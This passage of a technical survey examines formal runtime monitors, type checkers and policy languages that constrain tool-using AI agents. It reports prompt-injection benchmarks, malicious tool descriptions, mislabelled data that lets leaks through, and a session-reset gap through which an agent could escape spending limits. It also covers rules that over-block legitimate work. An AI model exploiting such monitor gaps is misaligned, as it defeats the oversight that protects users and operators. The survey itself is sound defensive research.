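| | Without LEANGUARD | With LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded when the user was malicious | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded through data the agent read | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The results in the last row are very poor because the agents in this test had no permission to change anything, so they failed most tasks that required changes. The telecom results are more informative because harmless telecom tasks rarely require changes. Agents completed about 75% of these tasks with or without the monitor, while the monitor reduced the success rate of attacks by a malicious user from 55.1% to 2.4%.

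In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LEANGUARD allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill or a manipulated diagnosis, which a monitor that checks only tool calls cannot prevent.

Explaining refusals also changed what the agents did next. When a refusal came without an explanation, they often proposed the same call again. With explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that the agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. The policy ruled out some of the other refused actions entirely, so the agents had no acceptable way to carry them out.

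LEANGUARD can also search for a corrected call and prove that the policy allows it. For example, if a customer has spent $60 of a $100 budget and the agent proposes to spend another $70, the search might reduce the amount to $40. It found a correction that it could prove was allowed for 88 of 252 refusals caused by the value of an argument, typically in two milliseconds. The search ran only on recorded refusals, so no agent has yet received such a correction.

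The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, but the user may not want it. A developer therefore has to specify which changes preserve the user's intention. For example, spending $40 instead of $70 is acceptable only for some purchases. For the calendar agent, replacing a refused email with a standard notice of the new time would be a good candidate.

### Checking a program before it runs

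A monitor that receives one call at a time cannot make the agent send Bob an email later. If the agent first writes a program for the task, a checker can examine the whole program and reject it if it moves a meeting without notifying anyone.

Zhou and colleagues use a programming language's type system as the checker. Types distinguish kinds of data, such as numbers and text, and in Haskell they also show which outside effects a program can have. Their system, Elba, has the agent write Haskell programs and runs only those that pass the type check. If a program fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

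One of their examples is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create such values. If the agent invents an entry, its program fails the check. In a test, none of Elba's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

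The agent can plan as it goes, because its program can pass a result back to the model, which then writes another program. The new program must obey the same restrictions or stricter ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents in this way. The theorem does not help enforce a rule that the developer's types fail to express.

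For information flow, Elba reuses an existing Haskell library that checks labels while the program runs, so it detects information-flow violations partway through a task, not before it starts. The table shows how many of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks Elba and CaMeL each completed with four recent models when there was no attack.

| | With flow policies | Without flow policies |
|---|---|---|
| Elba | 8 to 10 | 14 to 18 |
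| CaMeL | 4 to 6 | 13 to 17 |

The models resisted all the benchmark's standard attacks even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worse case, in which any model call that read an injected instruction received only that instruction as its task. Between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none of 2,940 succeeded with them. AgentDojo's scoring had counted 29 of the 2,940 as successes because the agent opened a certain web address, but a manual review found no violation. This is strong evidence that the policies work, since the protection did not depend on the model resisting the attacks. But Elba took about three times as long as CaMeL.

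Types might also enforce the mustlist. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding linear types, which require a program to use a value exactly once. Suppose `update_event` returned one such value for each attendee, and only an email to that attendee could use it up. A program that didn't email Bob would then fail the type check. Bob could still go without an email if the program crashed after the update but before sending it.

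*ACE*, which Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, also checks a plan before running it. A malicious tool can influence the planner through its own description. In the paper's example, one taxi app's description tells the planner to ignore a competing app. ACE therefore plans from the user's request alone, without information about the installed tools. The plan refers to abstract tools such as "fare calculator", and ACE then matches each one with an installed tool.

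Before running the plan, ACE follows the labels through it. Loops need special care, as in this simplified version of one of their examples:

```
a = ""
repeat 4 times:
    network_send(a)
    a = load_bank_details()
```

In the first iteration, the program sends an empty text, which is harmless. But then `a` contains bank details, which the program sends in the second iteration. ACE checks the loop repeatedly until the labels stop changing, so it finds the leak and rejects the plan before the program sends anything.

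ACE also tracks implicit flows through `if` conditions, so it would refuse the calendar agent's whole plan unless the policy allowed the email tool to receive private calendar data. But it would refuse before the agent moved the meeting, so Bob would still have the right time.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt injections, ACE never ran the attacker's tool. It ran the expected tool successfully in 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the models it used. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally guarantee that their privacy check is sound, because ACE's plans are written in a restricted form of Python whose behaviour is too complex to analyse fully. As future work, they suggest a purpose-built language with a proof of non-interference.

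### Rule enforcement in commercial platforms

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a monitor of this kind for agents on its Bedrock AgentCore platform. AWS announced it in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026). Requests to tools go through a gateway, which checks them against rules in AWS's policy language, Cedar. Developers can also write rules in ordinary English, which the service translates into Cedar. The gateway refuses any request that no rule permits. But, as AWS points out, it checks only the traffic that developers route through it, so the rules don't apply to tools that an agent can reach directly.

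Since June 2026, policies can also use the results of AWS's content filters, which check for harmful text and sensitive information (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*). The gateway applies such a rule the same way every time, but the rule can be no more reliable than the filter's results.

Cedar's rules are simple enough for mathematical analysis. According to AWS News' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026), the Cedar Analysis tool finds logical errors, conflicts and redundant rules. AWS created an extended language, Dogwood, for rules about earlier events. Its rules can require that something happened within a certain period, or count and add up past events. In an example from AWS, an agent may transfer money to an account only after looking up that account's balance. Dogwood's operators refer only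 to the past, so they cannot require a later action, such as emailing Bob after an update.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on the extension's rules about earlier events, so developers lose automatic conflict detection for those rules. InfoQ also warns that a rule may be correct for calls made one after another but fail when an agent makes several at once.

The gateway's record of events covers only one session, and the customer's software supplies the session identifier with each request (AWS's *Temporal policies*). If that software starts a new session, a rule that requires an earlier lookup blocks the transfer until the agent repeats the lookup. But the total counted against a spending limit resets to zero, and a ban on sending email after reading private data no longer applies. Developers therefore have to keep the identifier out of the agent's control, because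 otherwise the agent could escape the limit and the ban without altering the gateway.

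## Who labels the data and the tools, and why the labels can be wrong

A monitor that enforces SPEC1 compares labels rather than reading an event and judging whether it is private, so it depends on whoever assigned the labels. If a label is wrong, the monitor can apply the rule correctly and still approve a leak.

Suppose the calendar server uses each event's guest list to label the event with the people who may read it. The user added the medical appointment without inviting anyone, so its guest list is empty. The server's programmer was thinking of shared meetings and treated an empty list as "no restriction". The appointment therefore gets the label "everyone" instead of {user}.

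| Step | With the correct label | With the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| `list_events` returns the appointment | {user} | Everyone |
| `list_events` returns the work meeting | {user, Bob} | {user, Bob} |
| The agent writes Bob an email based on both events | {user} | {user, Bob} |
| The monitor checks whether Bob may read the email | Block | Allow |

Bob learns about the appointment, and the monitor's log shows a permitted email. A proof that the monitor enforces SPEC1 would still be valid, because it assumes correct labels. The mistake also affects every other event without guests, which are the events the user is most likely to want to keep private.

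Wrong labels on tools can cause leaks too. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a tool that was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but whose code uploaded the file to an outside service. If the tool were labelled as local based on its description, a monitor that keeps private data away from external tools would let the agent pass a medical letter to it.

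### Required tags

Doshi and colleagues want MCP to require tags from every server, each with a key and a value. They envision at least three:

| Tag | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the tool can do | Read-only, write-only, read-write, execute |
| Confidentiality | Whether data is sensitive | Public, private |
| Trust level | Whether the tool's output is verified | Verified, untrusted |

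Servers could add other keys, such as `is_PII` for personally identifiable information, with the values "yes", "no" and "unsure". A monitor could then stop data tagged `private` from reaching any tool with the capability `external_write`, and ask the user about data whose `is_PII` tag is "unsure".

The third value, "unsure", means a server's author doesn't have to guess in doubtful cases. But it helps only when the author recognises the doubt, and the programmer who mislabelled the appointment did not. An author could also tag everything "unsure", which is never wrong but leaves the user to approve every flow.

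The example policy is cruder than SPEC1. Tagging a meeting with Bob as `private` would stop the agent from telling strangers about it, but would also stop it from telling Bob. SPEC1 needs a tag that lists who may read each event. The scheme allows new keys, but servers and monitors would have to use them with the same meaning.

### The hints MCP has now

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already lets servers attach four optional yes-or-no hints to a tool. Its maintainers reviewed these hints in a March 2026 blog post. If a hint is missing, the client (the software on the agent's side) should assume the default.

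| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | True |

The defaults are cautious, since a client should treat an unlabelled tool as possibly destructive and in contact with the outside world. But none of the hints covers confidentiality, so a monitor can't use them to check SPEC1. The closest is `openWorldHint`, but it is true both for tools that bring in untrusted text, such as a web search, and for tools that send data out, such as `send_email`.

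Clients must also treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use information it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. In the resulting compromise, each client decides how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server.

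The maintainers warn that hints don't enforce anything, because a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files. They recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft. They also argue that risk depends on the whole session, not on a single tool, and a server's developer cannot know which other servers' tools will be present.

The maintainers ask whether each proposed annotation is a hint, which is still useful if some servers get it wrong, or a contract, which is useful only when it is true. They would put a contract in the authorisation system or the runtime instead. By this test, the tags that Doshi and colleagues propose are contracts, because one false tag can break the guarantee. But the two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Doshi and colleagues also leave enforcement to a separate monitor and would trust tags without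 further checks only for a company's own tools. A company could start tagging its own tools now, because MCP tools have a `_meta` field for custom keys, although off-the-shelf clients would ignore those keys.

### One calendar, several labels

A capability belongs to a tool, but confidentiality often differs between the items that a tool returns. For example, `list_events` returns the medical appointment and the meeting with Bob. Labeling the whole tool {user} prevents the agent from emailing Bob about the meeting, while labeling it {user, Bob} lets the agent tell him about the medical appointment. Each event therefore needs its own label, and sometimes each field does, because Bob may need to know an event's new time but not why it changed.

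Microsoft now offers FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. In FIDES, every piece of content carries two labels. One marks the content as trusted or untrusted, and the other marks it as public, private or tied to a user's identity.

MCP's current hints describe only tools, so a server cannot use them to distinguish one event from another. SEP-1913, a draft proposal by engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, would add annotations to results. A summary on the page of a related proposal, *SEP-1862*, lists hints for sensitive data, private data, outside data and malicious activity, along with a record of sources. A server could annotate each item in a mixed result separately.

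These annotations would also spread through the session. The session's sensitivity could rise from low to medium or high but never fall. A yes-or-no hint would become true for the session once any result set it to true, and the list of sources would only grow. If the agent read a meeting marked "medium" and then an appointment marked "high", the session would stay at "high". The client could then refuse to send private data to any tool marked open-world.

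This would be a useful defence against theft, but it wouldn't implement SPEC1. A level such as "high" doesn't record who may read the data, and a session-wide label would block the harmless email to Bob along with the leak. Labelling each event separately helps only if the client keeps the events apart, for example in variables. The annotations would also come from the server, so a malicious or faulty server could still mislabel its data.

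SEP-1913 is not yet part of MCP. It was not among the 36 accepted or final proposals in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* in May 2026, and the project still listed it as a draft in July, meaning that it had a sponsor but was only under informal review. The next version of the protocol is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Under the usual timetable, proposals must be final two and a half months before a release, so SEP-1913 would have to be final by mid-January or wait until at least September.

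### Keeping labels without sessions

Since the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dropped sessions on 28 July 2026, a server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. According to MCP, this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and use it with several tools.

That visibility is a weakness for safety labels, because if a server stored "this session has read private data" under a handle, the model could lose the label by omitting the handle or using another one. The client, or a gateway that all its calls pass through, should keep the label instead.

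The new design does suit one part of SEP-1913, which would let clients attach annotations to requests. Every request now carries its own metadata, so the client could send the current label each time. Requests also name the tool in a header, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the message, but it must still read the arguments and their labels to enforce a flow rule.

Labels also have to persist after the session ends, as Flowsh's file labels do. For a calendar event, the server has to store the label and return it with the event's details.

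### Labels from tool authors

Tool authors know best what their tools do, but many provide no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 servers from MCP's official registry. All were packages from npm, a public store of JavaScript software, that run on the user's own computer. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of those servers' 2,766 tools had no hints. Authors seem to decide once for a whole server, since 72 servers had hints on every tool and 122 had none.

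Remote servers appear to use the hints more. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers in the same registry and found the hints in wide use, but they consider the hints too coarse. For example, `idempotentHint` can indicate that a call is safe to repeat, but no hint indicates whether a payment that timed out went through.

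Missing hints can do harm because most clients do not apply the cautious defaults. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and development kits that connect models to MCP tools. By default, 32 had no approval step for ordinary calls, and for 39 a destructive hint made no difference. An "unsure" tag would have no effect in such software until its developers added a confirmation step.

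They also calculated what would happen if every application asked the user before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. Across all pairings of the destructive tools in their sample with 25 applications, the share in which the tool could run without an enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Users would also see many more prompts. For tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of pairings in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Treating every missing label as "unsure" would probably have a similar effect, and people read prompts less carefully when there are many of them.

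The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their developers labelled as safe. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when Yao and colleagues include tools that their automated search had overlooked. Some of these developers may have labelled their tools honestly, because Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, whereas MCP distinguishes destructive changes from additions. Under MCP's definition, the developer of an email tool could reasonably mark it non-destructive. Requiring a label will not make it reliable if careful people interpret it differently.

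There is more evidence on whether tools' written descriptions are accurate. Shi and colleagues compared descriptions with code for 17,030 tools and found mismatches in 1,907, or 11.2%. On 35% of the servers, at least one tool had a mismatch. About three quarters of the mismatches concerned a tool's main function, and the most common kind was a description that included something the code did not do. According to its description, one tool asked for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order directly. The rest were side effects missing from the description, such as changing file permissions or sending data elsewhere.

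Some of these descriptions may be deliberate lies, but outdated documentation and unfinished features can produce the same mismatch. Descriptions are only indirect evidence of how accurate tags are, because an author might take more care over a tag that controls what a tool may do. But an author who wants the tool to run without prompts has a reason to choose the most permissive tag.

### Labels from the company, the data or a model

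The company that deploys an agent can write the labels itself. It knows which data it considers confidential, and it would be harmed by a leak. But the work grows with the number of tools. The median server in Afsar's sample had 8 tools and the largest had 300. If every tool had three tags, ten servers with eight tools each would need 240 tags, in addition to any labels on events.

These labels can also become outdated when a supplier changes a tool. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ETDI, in which suppliers sign each version of a tool's definition so that clients can detect changes. The signature shows who wrote the definition but doesn't guarantee that it is true, and the tool's code can change while the definition stays the same.

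It takes less work to base labels on existing records, such as guest lists, folder permissions and email senders, because a program can then label thousands of events without human help. But the labels are only as reliable as the records. If the user pastes a doctor's letter into the description of a team meeting, the letter gets the meeting's label and everyone invited is allowed to read it. Trust labels can be wrong too, because an email from a colleague may contain text forwarded from a stranger.

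A model can infer labels where no useful records exist, but it may miss confidential events with harmless-looking titles, such as the "Northwind call". If the model wrongly marks 1% of 500 private events as public, the monitor will let the agent disclose those five events to anyone, any number of times. An attacker can also write an invitation designed to make the model classify it as trusted.

One way to limit this damage is to let the model tighten but never loosen a label that came from the guest list. If the model misses private content in a shared event, the event keeps the protection it already had. If the model tightens a label unnecessarily, the agent asks the user or leaves something out.

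Models label tools better when they can read the code. Yao and colleagues had two models classify tools from their source code, with a third settling disagreements, and compared the results with human judgements on 60 tools. The models' labels matched the human judgements on what kind of confirmation the tool required in 58 cases. They also matched on whether a tool was destructive in 51 of the 56 cases where the humans were sure, and in the other five the models gave the stricter label.

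### Checking labels against the code

Doshi and colleagues hope that some tags may eventually be verifiable against a tool's implementation. Current progress toward this includes a checker that Shi and colleagues built for tool descriptions. A program collects the tool's code and the functions it uses. A model is then queried on whether the description matches the code and, separately, whether it conflicts with the code. If the two answers are inconsistent, a further query to the model decides.

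The wording of the question mattered a lot. On 400 hand-checked tools, the first question alone found 47% of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. Combining both questions with the deciding query found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of the alarms were correct.

The 97% overstates how well the checker would do in ordinary use, because the checker had already flagged half of those 400 tools. People found 5 mismatches (2.5%) among the 200 tools it had passed. At that rate, it missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed in the full survey, so it found only about 83% of all the mismatches there. This estimate is rough because it rests on five cases.

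A tester can also run a tool and watch where its data goes, as *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes. In one experiment, the system reran 33 of the 35 code repositories that had completed a basic scan, this time with more thorough calls, and observed 60 data flows in 12 of them. Such tests can prove that a tool sends data somewhere, but not that it never does. Many servers are also hard to test automatically. In Afsar's sample, 37.5% failed to start properly and another 13.3% needed credentials.

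A client has no access to the code that a remote server runs. Afsar found that 49.7% of servers in the registry were available only remotely in August 2026, up from 42.6% less than six weeks earlier.

For a tool that runs locally, the company can enforce the label instead of checking it. If it runs the PDF converter in a sandbox without network access, the converter cannot upload the letter. A converter that relies on uploading would fail, which would also reveal that its description was false. A sandbox can enforce labels about what a tool can do, but it can't determine whether an event is confidential.

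### Certification and trusted vendors

For tools from outside the company, Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels before connecting a tool. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes an extension that controls which servers an agent may use, at what sensitivity level, and with which of their tools. Its immediate purpose was to let an agent safely use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Shi and colleagues want registries to require evidence that descriptions match the code, and to reject clear mismatches.

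Even simple screening could remove many bad descriptions. In the survey by Shi and colleagues, 183 servers, about 8% of the total, each had three or more mismatched tools and together accounted for 60% of all mismatches. The rest were spread over 592 servers with one or two each, which a reviewer could more easily miss. Choosing well-known servers helps somewhat with missing hints. In Afsar's small hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had no hints, compared with 58.8% in the random sample.

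The main drawback of certification is a smaller choice of tools. The registry grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135 in 39 days, or about 195 a day, far faster than anyone could review them carefully. A company that accepts only certified servers would have to do without most of the registry, including specialised tools from small developers who can't afford a review.

A certificate also applies only to the version that the reviewer examined. After each update, the company has to either wait for a new review, which may delay a security fix, or run unreviewed code. The operator of a remote server can change its code without the company noticing, so a company that relies on the certificate also has to trust the operator.

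Even a careful vendor can supply only some of the labels. Google could certify that its calendar server reports guest lists correctly, but it cannot know that a user wants to hide a shared event's note from one of the guests. For the calendar agent, the vendor could label what each tool can do, the guest list could determine who may read each event, and the user could restrict particular events further. If the user forgets to restrict the note, the monitor will let the agent send it to that guest.

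## How many requirements can be written as rules, and what the rules cost

SPEC1 is hard to enforce because it needs a reliable label on every calendar event. Many other requirements need no labels. For example, a program can stop an agent from moving a meeting to a time in the past just by reading the arguments of one tool call. The value of formal rules therefore depends partly on how many requirements are this easy to check, how many need data-flow or ordering rules, and how many can't be checked by any program.

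*Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to count how many requirements can be written as rules. It reviews existing benchmarks, classifies the requirements in three policies, and tests agents with and without rules.

### Most benchmarks have nothing precise to enforce

Hong and colleagues found 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents with tools. They sorted them by the safety instructions that the tested agent receives:

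| Instructions | General-purpose agents | Task-specific agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 11 |
| A vague goal, such as discretion | 14 | 5 |
| Concrete rules | 0 | 5 |
| Rules for one particular task | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear from the paper | 2 | 3 |

The first two rows contain 68 of the 80 benchmarks (85%). For these, a program cannot decide whether an agent complied, because there is no definite requirement to compare its behaviour with. In AgentHarm, for instance, an agent is expected to refuse to forge a passport but is never instructed to put safety before obedience.

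Common sense is a poor substitute for written rules because people disagree about it. One benchmark requires an agent to ask before sharing any private information, while another requires it to judge from the social context without asking. A third, CRMArenaPro, has two questions about whether a sales lead is qualified that differ only in their opening words. The agent is supposed to refuse one as a privacy violation and answer the other, and no written rule fits both.

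The 85% describes how researchers design tests. A company that deploys a customer-service agent may well have a detailed written policy already.

### Simple checks cover most written requirements

Only five benchmarks had concrete rules for the agent as a whole, and four of those concerned customer service. Hong and colleagues chose the airline policy from τ²-bench and the policy from CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant. They added the medical-records policy that language models had written for MedAgentBench's tools, partly through automated hazard analysis.

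They then removed sentences that contained no requirement for the agent, and judged by hand whether a program could enforce each of the rest.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by rules | Of these, need temporal logic or information-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 0 |
| Car | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 5 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) | 5 (5%) |

About two thirds of the 93 need only a check on a call's arguments, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Most of the others need a fixed format for calls, a confirmation prompt shown by the software rather than the model, or a standard message in place of free text. These safeguards are ordinary programming tasks, but the benchmarks' tools often lack them. For instance, the airline's cancellation tool accepts a flight the customer has already taken.

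### How much weight the five can bear

These numbers may mean that developers should write simple checks and will rarely need anything more. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes most company policies as yes-or-no thresholds, such as whether a certain kind of step has occurred or whether the number of steps has reached a limit. Such rules are easy to write, but a monitor must keep a record of the run to apply them.

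The other reading is that the few remaining requirements guard against the worst losses. A policy for the calendar agent might have SPEC1 and a dozen simple requirements about valid times, ownership of events and confirmation of deletions. Counting requirements would make SPEC1 look marginal, even though it is the one that prevents Bob from learning about the medical appointment.

The study can't show which reading is right, because it counts every requirement equally and doesn't measure the harm each one prevents. Its sample also probably contains few flow requirements, because an airline assistant that serves one customer at a time, with tools only for bookings, has few ways to send data to the wrong person. All five of the harder requirements came from the medical policy, where they make up 15% of the enforceable ones. That figure is also weak evidence, since a model wrote the policy.

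The count also depends on how a developer encodes a requirement. *LEANGUARD* uses temporal operators for the same family of customer-service benchmarks, for example to require that an agent look up a booking before changing it. A developer could avoid the operator by having the tool that changes the booking look it up first.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,361 policies from the coding-agent instruction files of 64 popular software projects. It found that 16% of the policies depended on the order of events or the flow of data, compared with 4% of all 126 requirements in the other study, and that 81% of the projects had at least one such policy. Many of these policies concern good practice, such as running tests before saving a change to the project's history, but some protect secrets, such as one that forbids data from a configuration file from reaching the network.

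An agent that reads private data and can send messages therefore still needs flow rules, despite the 5% figure. That figure better supports writing simple checks first.

### Requirements that resist rules

Hong and colleagues sorted the 33 unenforceable requirements into four kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Persona and style | A medical assistant should stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgement |
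| No invented information | An airline's agent may pass on only what came from the customer or the tools |
| Following a procedure | The agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip |
| Common sense | The agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks |

The requirement about procedure resembles an ordering rule, but its steps are questions in a conversation, not tool calls. The compensation requirement is hard to write as a rule because someone has to decide what counts as an explicit request.

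Developers can sometimes change a requirement so that a program can enforce it. They could strengthen the booking procedure by dividing the work between two agents, so that the one handling the trip starts only after the other has recorded the customer's details. They could weaken the compensation requirement by blocking the compensation tool until the customer has typed the word "compensation". That rule is precise but crude, because it would block the tool for a customer who asks for "something for the delay" and unlock it for one who writes "I don't want compensation". The agent could also promise compensation without using the tool.

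SPEC1 changed REQ1 in the same way by replacing "private" with a guest list. Hong and colleagues treat such changes as engineering decisions about acceptable risk and recommend model-based safeguards for whatever remains.

### The same agents with and without rules

In the third part of the study, Hong and colleagues ran agents on 50 airline tasks, 100 car tasks and 300 medical tasks. Agents with and without the rules all had the full policy in their prompts, and another model played the user. For the medical agent, they programmed 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements, because most of the others needed expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. They also wrote 50 adversarial medical tasks in which the user tries to make the agent break a rule.

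In the table, a run counts as a violation if the agent broke at least one enforceable requirement. Each p-value compares task completion in a version without rules with task completion in the version that has them. It is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the rules had no effect.

| Test | Tools | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
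| Airline, GPT-4o | Without rules | 52% | 36% | 0.18 |
| | With rules | 0% | 48% | |
| Airline, GPT-5 | Without rules | 20% | 68% | 1.00 |
| | With rules | 0% | 70% | |
| Car, GPT-5 | Without rules | 21% | 59% | below 0.01 |
| | With rules | 0% | 72% | |
| Medical, GPT-5 | General database requests | 39% | 64% | 0.27 |
| | Eight specific tools | 23% | 59% | below 0.01 |
| | Eight specific tools with rules | 0% | 67% | |
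| Medical, adversarial, GPT-5 | General database requests | 78% | Not measured | |
| | Eight specific tools | 62% | Not measured | |
| | Eight specific tools with rules | 0% | Not measured | |

The zeros show only that the checks ran, because the same checks block violations in one version and count them in the others. The rates without rules are more informative because they show that agents often broke the policy in their prompts even when nobody was attacking them. The agent's score also rose from 0.83 to 0.97 on CAR-bench's own compliance measure, which relies partly on a model as judge, so the evidence of improvement does not come only from the rules' own count.

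The zero in the medical case covers only the 23 requirements that were programmed. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used models to turn the same policy into a larger set of rules in Cedar, Amazon's policy language, and replayed the recorded runs. Their rules blocked 167 of the 300 ordinary runs that had counted as free of violations. But they also blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, which is close to banning changes. Mondl and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such software, measured how much of the policy their rules covered, but not whether an agent could still do its job.

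Task completion rose in every comparison, but only two of the five differences are statistically significant. GPT-5 completed 35 of the 50 airline tasks with rules and 34 without, and 50 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate loss or gain. Refusals may not explain all the improvement. Many airline and medical tools with rules required extra arguments, such as the customer's identity, which might have prompted the agent to look up facts it would otherwise have skipped. The car tools needed no extra arguments, so the car result is the clearest evidence that rules can help.

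### Why a refusal can help, and when it does harm

Hong and colleagues suggest that refusing a tool call stops the agent from finishing with a wrong result, and that the agent can learn from the error message which requirement it broke. If a customer demands a refund on a non-refundable ticket and the agent gives in, a rule blocks the cancellation, and the agent can then correctly explain that the ticket is not refundable.

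The gain from blocking a call depends on how the benchmark scores the task. In the airline tasks, a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state and the run fails, so blocking the call cannot lower the score. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success on these tasks, and that almost all of the gain came from checking whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. The checks added little where the tools already enforced their own conditions.

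How much the explanation itself adds varies: little in the *LEANGUARD* tests, but much more in those of Summers and colleagues.

Blocking actions lowers an agent's success rate when the usual way of doing a task is forbidden. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a strict security policy reduced coding agents' success from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks whose reference solutions no longer worked under the policy, and from 73.8% to 71.8% on the others. In two tasks that were run many times, the median cost of a run roughly tripled, nearly always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling software from source code. A developer can estimate the drop in success before deploying an agent by checking which known solutions the policy would block.

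Rules can sharply reduce task completion when legitimate work looks the same as an attack. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested rules on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo that allowed an agent to open links, or write to people and channels, only if the user had named them. Successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but task completion without attacks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. If the user asks for a summary of an article Bob posted, for example, the agent has to open a link it found in a message, which is also what an injected instruction would tell it to do. Data-flow systems also did badly on these tasks. On the banking tasks, where users mostly pay people they have named or paid before, task completion fell by only about eight points.

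### Turning a policy document into rules

A refusal may also be plainly wrong because the rule does not match the policy. NOMOS is a system for translating written policies into rules, and Yu and colleagues used it to measure how often the translation goes wrong. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing from a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times.
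3. A program checks whether each proposed rule can work with the tools that exist, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that most of the five attempts produced.
4. The program writes out the remaining rules with the clauses they came from.

Enforcing the finished rules involves no model. The translation started with 79 candidate rules for the τ²-bench airline and 53 for its online shop. The checks found structural defects in 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the shop candidates. After the program removed rejected and duplicate rules, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules were left.

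The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no customer could be authenticated. The program detected this circular condition and exempted the two tools. Another candidate rule required the customer's confirmation just to check a flight's status.

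To find out how much the checks matter, Yu and colleagues switched them all off for a separate batch of candidates. Eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five shop rules that the system then produced could not work. With the checks on, every rule could work. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes, so a better translator does not remove the need for checking.

These checks cover only a rule's structure. In a policy for a telephone company, the agent must verify that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error when they replayed old runs of an agent without rules and found that the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

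One airline clause forbids changes to basic economy flights, but another allows customers to upgrade the cabin. The NOMOS rule mistakenly refuses the upgrades as well. A hand-written set of rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it.

Yu and colleagues counted violations with those hand-written rules, so their results are more informative than if they had counted with the rules that did the blocking. They ran the tests with a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 26B.

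| | Without rules | With NOMOS rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline changes that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Airline tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop changes that broke the policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Shop tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completion is significant on a single attempt. But the airline agent's chance of completing a task in all three attempts rose significantly, from 23% to 37%. The shop agent also improved in a way that its completion rate doesn't show, since 52 of its 239 successful runs without rules broke the policy, compared with 11 of 229 with rules.

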